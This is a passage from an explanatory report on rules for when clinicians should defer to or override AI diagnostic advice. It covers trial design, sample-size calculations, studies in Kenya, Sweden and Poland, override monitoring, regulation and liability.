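| advice with free choice | the clinician, who may accept or reject the advice | the effect of the advice |
| the same advice with the rule | the clinician, within the limits of the rule | **the effect of the rule** |
| AI alone, where the law allows it | the AI | the effect of removing the clinician's remaining freedom |

A hospital that can run only two arms should provide the AI advice in both, with clinicians following the rule in one and choosing freely in the other. If it compares the rule with usual care instead, it might find that accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. But if the advice with free choice would have raised accuracy by 5 points, adding the rule lowered accuracy by 1 point, and the trial would still make the rule look like a success.

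The second and third arms need the same software, screen and training. If only the clinicians under the rule attend a class on the AI's typical mistakes, the class rather than the rule could explain any difference in results. The hospital should also count every patient in the arm it assigned them to, even if the clinician broke the rule. Clinicians probably break it most often for unusual patients, so leaving those patients out would make the mix of patients differ between the arms.

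### Randomizing patients, clinicians or sites

If the hospital randomizes patients, the same clinician works under the rule for one patient and chooses freely for the next. That balances the arms well, but she carries habits from one arm to the other. After a week of naming a fact for every override under the rule, she may also look for one when she is free to choose. The free-choice arm then resembles the rule arm, and the trial underestimates the rule's effect.

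A trial of AI advice in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics avoided some mixing between its arms by randomizing clinicians rather than patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues explain in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) that clinicians could not realistically switch between working with and without the AI from one patient to the next. The arms still mixed a little, because 306 patients saw clinicians from both arms, a configuration error briefly gave the AI to some clinicians in the control arm, and clinicians in the same clinic could talk to each other. Such mixing makes a real effect look smaller.

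Randomizing whole hospitals or clinics prevents most of the mixing, but it takes many more patients because patients of the same clinician or clinic tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. Statisticians multiply the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients in each group and ρ measures how alike their results are. The Kenyan researchers planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. With the same ρ and 1,000 patients per hospital, the design effect would be 6.6.

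Randomizing clinicians is usually the best compromise for testing a deferral rule. Randomizing whole sites makes more sense if teams decide together, because a junior doctor will struggle to follow a rule that her consultant is free to ignore.

### Choosing outcomes

The share of correct diagnoses is the most direct measure of a deferral rule, but a rule can raise that share and still harm patients. The hospital should also measure time to diagnosis, harm from missed or delayed treatment, and unnecessary tests. It should weigh misses against false alarms in the ratio it set when it wrote the rule.

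Deaths and hospital admissions matter most to patients but are rare in primary care. Simulations for the Kenyan trial indicated that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these events. The researchers instead used a broader outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. It covered patients who returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This provides more events to count, but some of them, such as a slow recovery from a virus, may have nothing to do with the clinician's decision.

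The people who collect and judge outcomes should not know which arm a patient was in. In Kenya, research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing their arm, and the doctors who judged treatment failures did not see the AI's advice.

### Why changed decisions determine the size of a trial

A deferral rule can help or harm only the patients for whom it changes the decision. A trial may therefore enrol thousands of people and still provide very little evidence about the rule if the rule changes few decisions.

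The rule's effect is easiest to see in a paired design. For each patient, a clinician first decides freely after seeing the AI's advice, and the hospital then works out what the rule would have required. Suppose the rule would change 5 per cent of decisions, and 60 per cent of those changes would be improvements. Per 100 patients, that is 3 improvements and 2 new errors, a net gain of one correct decision.

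If the rule made no difference to accuracy, half of the changes would be improvements. The trial must have enough changed decisions to distinguish 60 per cent from 50 per cent. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, counting errors in both directions, and want an 80 per cent chance (the power) of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

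n = [ (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5) ]²

n = [ (0.980 + 0.412) / 0.1 ]² = 13.92² ≈ 194.

The hospital needs 194 changed decisions with a known diagnosis. Only 5 per cent of decisions change, so it has to enrol about 3,900 patients (194 / 0.05 = 3,880). Other assumptions give very different numbers.

| Decisions the rule changes | Changes that are improvements | Changed decisions needed | Patients needed | Net gain per 100 patients |
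|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 194 | **3,880** | 1 |
| 5% | 70% | 47 | 940 | 2 |
| 5% | 55% | 783 | 15,660 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 60% | 194 | 19,400 | 0.2 |

If the hospital can verify only 80 per cent of the changed cases, it needs about 4,850 patients instead of 3,880. The larger number is enough only if the missing diagnoses do not differ systematically from the others.

The calculation also weights all errors equally. Of 194 changes, about 116 would be improvements and 78 would be new errors. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If every improvement avoided a false alarm and every new error was a miss, the rule would prevent 116 units of harm and cause 780. The hospital should therefore count the changes in each direction separately.

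A trial with separate arms needs far more patients than a paired study. To distinguish 86 per cent accuracy under free choice from 87 per cent under the rule, it would need about 18,300 patients in each arm, all with a verified diagnosis. Randomizing clinicians, with a design effect of 1.5, would raise the total from about 36,700 to 55,000. A paired study needs fewer because it tests both approaches on the same patients, which removes the differences between patients. But each patient receives only one treatment, so a paired study can compare diagnoses but not recoveries. It also can't show how the rule affects clinicians who have to follow it in practice.

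### When a trial cannot observe every outcome

A trial with separate arms also can't show whether a patient who was treated at once would have fallen ill without treatment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out what a trial can still establish.

In their framework, the clinician makes an error if she doesn't treat a patient who then falls ill, or treats one who would have stayed well without treatment. A trial randomly selects the patients for whom she sees the AI's advice. The advice must affect a patient only through her decision, and whether she sees it for one patient must not influence her decision about another. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients in each arm.

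| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| untreated, fell ill (misses) | 30 | 25 |
| untreated, stayed well | 670 | 695 |
| treated, need unknown | 300 | 280 |

Random assignment gives both arms the same number of patients who would stay well without treatment, apart from chance. Clinicians with advice correctly left 25 more of these patients untreated, so they must have treated 25 fewer needlessly. They also missed 5 fewer patients who needed treatment, for a total of 30 fewer errors. The hospital can calculate this difference even though it cannot tell how many of the 300 or 280 treated patients needed treatment. If a miss counts as much as ten needless treatments, harm falls by the equivalent of 5 × 10 + 25 = 75 needless treatments.

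The same subtraction would measure the effect of the deferral rule if clinicians in both arms saw the advice but only one arm had to follow the rule.

The framework can also compare clinicians with an AI that decides alone, without letting the AI decide for any patient. The software can calculate its advice for every patient, whether or not a clinician sees it. Suppose that, in the arm without advice, the AI would have treated 100 patients whom clinicians left untreated. If 10 of these fell ill and 90 stayed well, the AI would have made 80 more errors than the clinicians. Suppose the AI would also have left untreated 60 patients whom clinicians treated. It would have made 60 fewer errors on these patients than the clinicians if none needed treatment, and 60 more if all did. Overall, the AI alone would have made between 20 and 140 more errors than the clinicians.

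The arm with advice can narrow this range. The AI advised against treating 660 patients in each arm. In the arm without advice, clinicians left 600 of them untreated, and 20 fell ill. Suppose that clinicians who saw the advice left 630 untreated, and 22 fell ill. We don't know how many of the 30 they treated would have fallen ill without treatment, so the total for all 660 is between 22 and 52. Since the groups are alike, the same range applies to the arm without advice. Between 2 and 32 of the 60 patients treated there therefore needed treatment, and the AI alone would have made between 24 and 84 more errors.

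Ben-Michael and colleagues also derive a cautious policy for when to follow an AI. The human's decision stands unless the AI would do better in that kind of case even on the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. This protects patients from an untested AI, but it also favours clinicians wherever information is scarce, so a hospital that adopted the policy might keep clinicians in charge of decisions that the AI would probably make better.

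The researchers applied their method to interim data from 1,891 bail hearings in Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 24 per cent when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly reduce the judge's errors, and following the algorithm alone would have led to more needless cash bail. So few decisions changed that a small benefit would have been hard to detect, and the result for judges cannot be used to predict how clinicians would do.

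A further limitation in medicine is that decisions are judged under the framework only by what would happen without treatment. A decision to operate therefore counts as correct even if the patient would die either way. The hospital would need stronger assumptions to find out whether treatment helped. The advice can also affect patients directly, for example if a patient comes back sooner because a doctor mentioned an AI's warning.

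### Sepsis alerts

The sepsis studies, MASAI and the Kenyan trial examined AI advice in ordinary care. None of them gave two groups of clinicians the same advice and required only one group to follow a deferral rule, so they provide only indirect evidence about such a rule. The sepsis studies also show how misleading a comparison can be without randomization.

In studies published in 2022, researchers examined TREWS, a system that warns hospital staff of possible sepsis. Among patients who turned out to have sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it or did not evaluate it. The researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients.

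Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, so the analysis does not establish that they should defer to them. A clinician who confirms an alert already believes that the patient has sepsis, so she will usually order antibiotics soon, whether or not the alert persuaded her. The analysis also left out patients without sepsis, so it included the cases in which clinicians wrongly dismissed an alert but none in which they were right to dismiss one.

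*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts had examined their effects in practice. One was a cluster-randomized trial at a single centre in Thailand. With the alerts, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent without them. The trial is better evidence that the alerts speed up treatment, because clinicians did not choose who was in each arm. But the figures cover only patients with sepsis, so they do not show how many others received antibiotics they did not need.

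### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomized the women being screened rather than the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results for nearly 106,000 women who attended screening in 2021 and 2022. According to Lund University, the AI in the AI-supported arm gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or the usual two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

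The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Counting them identifies many of the cancers that screening missed, without biopsies on healthy women. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% CI 0.65 to 1.18).

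The researchers set out to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The result meets that standard because the top of the range is an 18 per cent increase, but it doesn't prove that interval cancers fell. Even in a trial this large, the rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers in one arm and 93 in the other. There were 75 and 89 invasive interval cancers, respectively.

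An interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women in the trial. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the control arm. The researchers took this as evidence that detection had not declined. A hospital testing a deferral rule could plan a similar check and stop the test early if misses increase.

In later results, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the additional cancers were a real benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But for the 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women, interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) fell by only about 0.2. On these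 estimates, most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

MASAI did test an explicit rule in a randomized trial, but it was a routing rule that determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, and a radiologist still read every one. The trial tested the rule and the AI's marks together, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. They also cannot show whether radiologists should have followed the marks more often, which would require a third arm with the same marks and a stricter rule for following them.

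An earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing a deferral rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI as an independent third reader beside two radiologists who did not see its results. If its score was above a fixed limit, the mammogram went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. The two radiologists therefore could not dismiss a high score on their own, although people still made the final decision. Dembrower and colleagues found this arrangement superior to conventional reading. The study was prospective but did not compare the rule with letting radiologists see the scores and decide for themselves. It therefore supports sending disagreements to a conference, but does not show that radiologists who saw the scores would have decided worse.

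### Primary care in Kenya

The Kenyan trial tested AI advice on a much wider range of decisions. Its 103 clinicians were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Fifty-two of them used a record system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o processed the record as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. They could accept, change or ignore its advice. The other 51 used the same system without the AI.

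Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI arm and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the control arm. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower in the AI arm (odds ratio 0.77, 95% CI 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference could be due to chance. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the split between the arms varied so much from clinic to clinic. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI arm and 24 in the control arm, while another had 90 and 585.

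The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits. In the AI arm, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74 per cent higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher. Clinical officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so part of this improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with a similar tool. In that study, managers encouraged clinicians to use the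 AI, whereas its use was not promoted in the trial.

The trial's best evidence about overriding comes from red alerts, which appeared when the AI flagged something in the clinician's record as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The published counts also include the panel's judgments of the clinicians' responses.

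| Response to the red alert | Alerts | Panel considered the response justified |
|---|---|---|
| followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| followed in part | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| not followed | 232 | **18 (8%)** |

If the panel was right, these clinicians overrode the AI far too often, and a rule that restricted overriding could have improved hundreds of decisions. But the panel rated the AI's advice as well as the clinician's response, so it knew what the AI had advised and may itself have deferred to it. The panel also judged from the record, so it could have missed good reasons for overriding that clinicians never wrote down.

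A third arm could test the rule directly. Its clinical officers would see the same alerts but would have to follow a red one unless they recorded a specific fact that made it wrong. This would give the panel the reasons that the current records lack. The researchers should hide the alerts from the panel and check how the patients fared. They should look especially closely at alerts like the 42 with poor advice, because an officer who follows every red alert would act on all of them.

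## Running the rule: monitoring, skills and responsibility

A deferral rule that does well in a trial may later stop working, because the software, the patients and the clinicians all change. A hospital that adopts one has to keep checking it and decide who is responsible for the decisions clinicians make under it.

### What to record for every case

The log needs five entries for each case:

- the clinician's first judgment, ideally with her estimate of the probability of disease
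- the advice as she saw it, with any confidence score and the version of the model
- her final decision
- her reason, if she overrode the advice
- the later diagnosis, with its date and how the hospital established it

Software can automatically log the AI's advice, the model version and the clinician's final decision. The version matters because a supplier may update the model on its own servers without changing what the clinician sees on screen. For a language model, the log should also include the text the model received, since different wording can produce different advice. The reason for an override should be a fact that a colleague can check, such as "implant placed in March", because "clinical judgment" doesn't help anyone who later reviews the case.

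The log also has to include cases where the clinician followed the advice. Otherwise reviewers can't tell how often she dropped a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice. If recording every first judgment takes too long, a random sample of cases will do.

### The same override rate with opposite results

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override an AI, but they learn little about the clinicians' judgment from that count. For example, two hypothetical departments each read 1,000 scans with a yes-or-no answer. In both, the AI is correct on 900 scans and the clinicians' first judgments are correct on 870. They disagree on 150 scans, and the AI is correct on 90 of these and the clinicians on 60. Each department overrides the AI on 50 scans, or 5 per cent, and keeps every answer on which the clinician and the AI agree.

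| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| overrides | 50 | 50 |
| share of overrides that were right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| wrong advice rejected when the first judgment was right | 40 of 60 (67%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| right advice rejected when the first judgment was wrong | 10 of 90 (11%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| right final decisions | **930** | **870** |

Department A gets 30 more scans right than the AI would alone. Department B gets 30 fewer, and does no better than it would without any AI. A manager who banned overrides because of the 5 per cent figure would help department B but harm department A.

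The share of overrides that were right is the most useful single measure, but it should be read alongside the rejection rates for correct and incorrect advice. A department whose only override was right would score 100 per cent, even if it had accepted wrong advice in the 59 other cases where its clinicians were initially right.

The hospital should also separate overrides that dismiss an AI warning from those in which the clinician suspects a disease the AI did not flag. Suppose department A's 40 right overrides all dismissed false alarms and its 10 wrong ones all missed a disease. If a missed disease does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, those overrides prevented the harm of 40 false alarms and caused the harm of 100.

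A single clinician's accuracy is hard to estimate from the log when they have made few overrides. If 40 of a department's 50 overrides were right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. For a clinician who was right in 4 of 5, it runs from about 38 to 96 per cent. Individual records are therefore useful for feedback but not for ranking colleagues. All these figures assume that the hospital has found out what condition each patient had, which usually requires follow-up or random testing.

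### When a rule expires

Updating the model can make a good rule harmful, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose an update raises the AI's score in department A from 900 to 950, and the 50 errors it corrects are all ones that the clinicians would have got right. Only 10 disagreements remain in which the clinicians are right. If the rule leaves them as free to override as before, and they go on rejecting right and wrong advice at the same rates, they make about 7 right overrides and 10 wrong ones. Their final decisions are then right about 947 times, slightly less often than the AI alone, although they read scans as well as before.

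Changes in patients or equipment can do the same, because the right rule depends on how common the disease is, and a new scanner can shift the AI's scores. Clinicians are unlikely to notice such changes one patient at a time. Sánchez points out that they can recognize an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but routine use of the sepsis model did not reveal that its risk estimates had become unreliable across the whole group of patients.

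Clinicians also change as experienced readers leave, trainees improve, and people get used to the software. The radiologists at first rejected 30 per cent of an AI's pulmonary embolism findings but rejected 12 per cent by the second year, so a rule based on their first-year behaviour would soon have been out of date.

A rule should expire after a set period, perhaps a year, and the hospital should review it sooner after a software update, a new scanner, a change in the share of patients with the disease or a large turnover of staff. A good log makes the review quicker. Judgments that clinicians made before seeing the model's advice don't depend on the model, so the hospital can run a new version on stored cases and count within days how often it disagrees with them. The developer must not have trained the new version on those cases. The hospital still has to monitor how clinicians respond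 to the new advice.

The same distinction helps in reading the trials of 2025 and 2026, since developers have replaced many of the models that researchers tested.

| Finding | What it depends on | How far to rely on it now |
|---|---|---|
| experts rated 918 of 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan clinics as safe and appropriate | the model | measure again with the current model |
| clinicians there fully followed only 195 of those alerts | the reader and the screen | a fair first guess for similar staff and software |
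| dermatology physicians kept 65 per cent of their right answers when the advice was wrong | mostly the reader, partly how convincing the wrong advice was | the figure could fall if newer models argue better |
| a language model alone scored 87 per cent, and physicians who used it 82 to 85 per cent | both | the gap will probably change |

Improving the model does not by itself stop readers from rejecting correct advice. If they keep rejecting it as often as before, the gap between their results and the model's will widen.

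### Whether clinicians lose the skill to work without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give endoscopists time to adjust.

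The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

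The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on the time spent withdrawing the camera, which would help to show whether endoscopists hurried. They still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients.

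Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would happen if those rates had been unusually high and then returned to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the decline seems to have been in detecting less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare to be sure.

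The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the patients and the endoscopists' care had stayed the same, the assisted rate might have been about 36 per cent, but it was 25.3 per cent, lower than before AI was introduced. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or endoscopists were searching less carefully even with AI on. If the patients had fewer adenomas, the case that endoscopists lost skill would be considerably weaker.

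"Deskilling" may be the wrong word for the fall, even if AI caused it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used polyp detection. Lost attention might come back quickly if clinicians knew they had no AI to back them up, while a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning endoscopists to months with or without AI and then testing all of them without it.

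A hospital does not have to wait for that trial, because practice without AI is cheap to arrange. It can build three kinds into the rule:

- Clinicians record a first judgment before seeing the advice in a random sample of cases. No patient loses the benefit of the AI, but clinicians may take less care if they know that advice is coming.
- Clinicians regularly read old cases with known diagnoses and then see their results. This puts no patient at risk and can include rare diseases.
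- The department works without AI for a few sessions a year, which also prepares it for a software failure. If accuracy is 84 per cent without AI and 88 per cent with it, 50 such readings cost about two extra errors.

The third kind is hard to justify for tasks where the AI prevents serious misses, so the hospital could use stored cases for those. It should also pool results from many clinicians, because it would need about 670 readings before and 670 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 84 to 78 per cent.

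### What regulators ask of human review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency reissued in January, lists four conditions that software must meet to avoid device regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with ordinary medical information, it must support the clinician's judgment without directing it, and it must let her review the basis of its recommendation so that she does not rely primarily on it. An AI that reads CT scans fails the first condition, so it remains a device.

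To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how it performed in studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review this information, and FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate one that predicts an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

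This condition applies to the software's intended use. It does not require any clinician to carry out the review, so a program could meet it even if nobody ever opened the explanation. It is also hard to reconcile with a rule that tells clinicians to follow the advice by default, because the exemption assumes that they rely on their own judgment. A hospital that wants such a rule has a stronger basis for it if the software is one that FDA has assessed as a device.

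The rules for language models are still developing. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess devices that use generative AI and monitor them after sale. Taylor (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year and finalize its guidance on AI-enabled devices.

The European Union's AI Act is more direct about overriding. Article 14, as quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. The EU has postponed this duty. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to a separate list of uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December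 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, with different terms for systems for public authorities. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) adds that the provisional deal in May included a way to limit the Act's requirements where medical-device law already imposes similar ones.

Under the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, clinicians should likewise be able to override AI decisions. Neither text prevents a hospital from having a deferral rule, but both affect its form. Software that blocked an override until a supervisor approved it would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. If the hospital instead asks the clinician to record a decisive fact, but lets her override the AI without one, she keeps the power to decide and reviewers can still see how she used it.

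Pozzi and colleagues criticize such provisions for leaving open when a clinician should override AI advice. A clinician who dislikes algorithms can reject reliable advice and still comply. A deferral rule can specify when to override.

### The case against relying on the clinician, and the case for keeping her

Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* that human review shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. In the article's example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's advice could lead to needless and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she faces a claim for delaying treatment if the AI was right. Human review assumes that clinicians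 already short of time and attention can also detect errors in systems whose workings they cannot inspect.

The two invented departments support much of this argument. Even the clinicians in department A, who override well, correct only 40 of the AI's 100 errors. The other 60 get through, 40 of them because the clinician made the same mistake. A developer who called these clinicians a failsafe would be wrong about more than half of the AI's errors.

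But removing the clinicians from department A would lose 30 correct decisions. Clinicians may know about an implant, a vaccination or a drug that is missing from the software's data. They also help the hospital discover when an update has gone wrong, because a sudden rise in disagreements is visible long before the true diagnoses arrive. Pozzi and colleagues mention other benefits of human control, including greater acceptance by patients and clarity about who is responsible.

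The BMJ argument is therefore a good reason to stop treating the clinician as the only safeguard, but a weaker reason to remove her. Each party could be responsible for what it can check. The developer would answer for the AI's error rate and for announcing new versions, the hospital for the rule and its monitoring, and the clinician for recognizing facts about her patient that the software lacks.

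### How liability can distort the choice

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the law may not divide responsibility so neatly. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 US adults a written case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a physician who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they judged a physician who rejected the advice no less harshly than one who accepted it.

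In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 56 per cent if the radiologist had used no AI and 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. The scan and the radiologist's error were the same each time. Participants in both experiments judged short written cases, without the expert witnesses and discussion of a real trial, so the percentages do not predict verdicts.

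Fear of a lawsuit could lead clinicians away from the best decision. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning and turns out to be wrong leaves a record that a jury may hold against her. If she orders a needless biopsy, a lawsuit is much less likely. Suppose a miss is ten times as harmful to patients as a false alarm, so that a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 9.1 per cent. If fear of a lawsuit leads her to treat a miss as 50 times as bad, her threshold falls to 2 per cent, and she will order biopsies for patients with a 5 per cent chance of cancer. For every 100 of them, she avoids 5 misses and causes 95 false alarms, a net harm equal to that of 45 false alarms.

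The same pressure can also discourage justified overrides. If an AI recommends the standard dose and a clinician knows a good reason to depart from it, Tobia's results suggest that she takes a greater legal risk by overriding the AI than by following it. She therefore has an incentive to follow the AI in broken-leg cases, where the hospital relies on her to override it.

A written rule could reduce the legal pressure to follow AI warnings. A radiologist who dismisses a low-risk warning can show that she followed accepted practice if her hospital has published a threshold and the evidence behind it. A reason she recorded before anyone knew the outcome is also more credible than one she gives in court. No experiment has established how much the published threshold or the recorded reason would persuade a jury.

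### What the clinician owes the patient

Some disagreements have no right answer that anyone could later find in a log. Pozzi and colleagues distinguish disagreements about the evidence, about how much weight to give it and about what matters to the patient. All three could arise in their example of a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. The software has the CT scan and perhaps the medical record. The physician can also see that the patient is stable, and hears that the patient fears bleeding on blood thinners because of earlier bad experiences. Both recommendations are cautious, but the software's is meant to prevent harm from the clot and the physician's is meant to prevent bleeding.

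They argue that such a disagreement creates a duty towards the patient. Because the physician accepts the software's diagnosis and rejects only its treatment, she cannot ignore the advice altogether. She has to tell the patient about the embolism, be open about how she reached her decision and keep monitoring. She also has to be able to give reasons, which is difficult if she has adopted a recommendation she cannot explain.

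Clinicians should also tell patients what the AI recommended when the patient's wishes could change the decision. The physician could explain that the software advised a full dose but she prefers to wait, and describe the risks of each option. It would make less sense to tell screened women about every faint shadow that an AI marked but a radiologist confidently identified as normal tissue, because this would worry them without giving them a useful choice.

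Pozzi and colleagues also value disagreement as a prompt to think again. Their physician might compromise on a short course of blood thinners, between the full dose and none. That could be the best plan, but it isn't automatically safer, since it might expose the patient to bleeding and still leave the clot undertreated. She needs evidence for the compromise, just as she would for either original option. Asking a second physician may not help, because treatment for an embolism has to start promptly and the colleague might recommend yet another plan.

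For these reasons, they conclude that no standard procedure should govern every disagreement between clinicians and AI. This is a sound objection to a rule that treats the blood-thinner decision like the reading of a scan. It is less persuasive when a later test will show who was right and the hospital has records of how often each has been right. A deferral rule can account for this difference if its first step is to establish whether the disagreement is about the facts or about which risk to take. If it is about which risk to take, the patient should decide, with the physician's advice. The log should mark these cases separately, because counts of right and wrong overrides do not apply to them.
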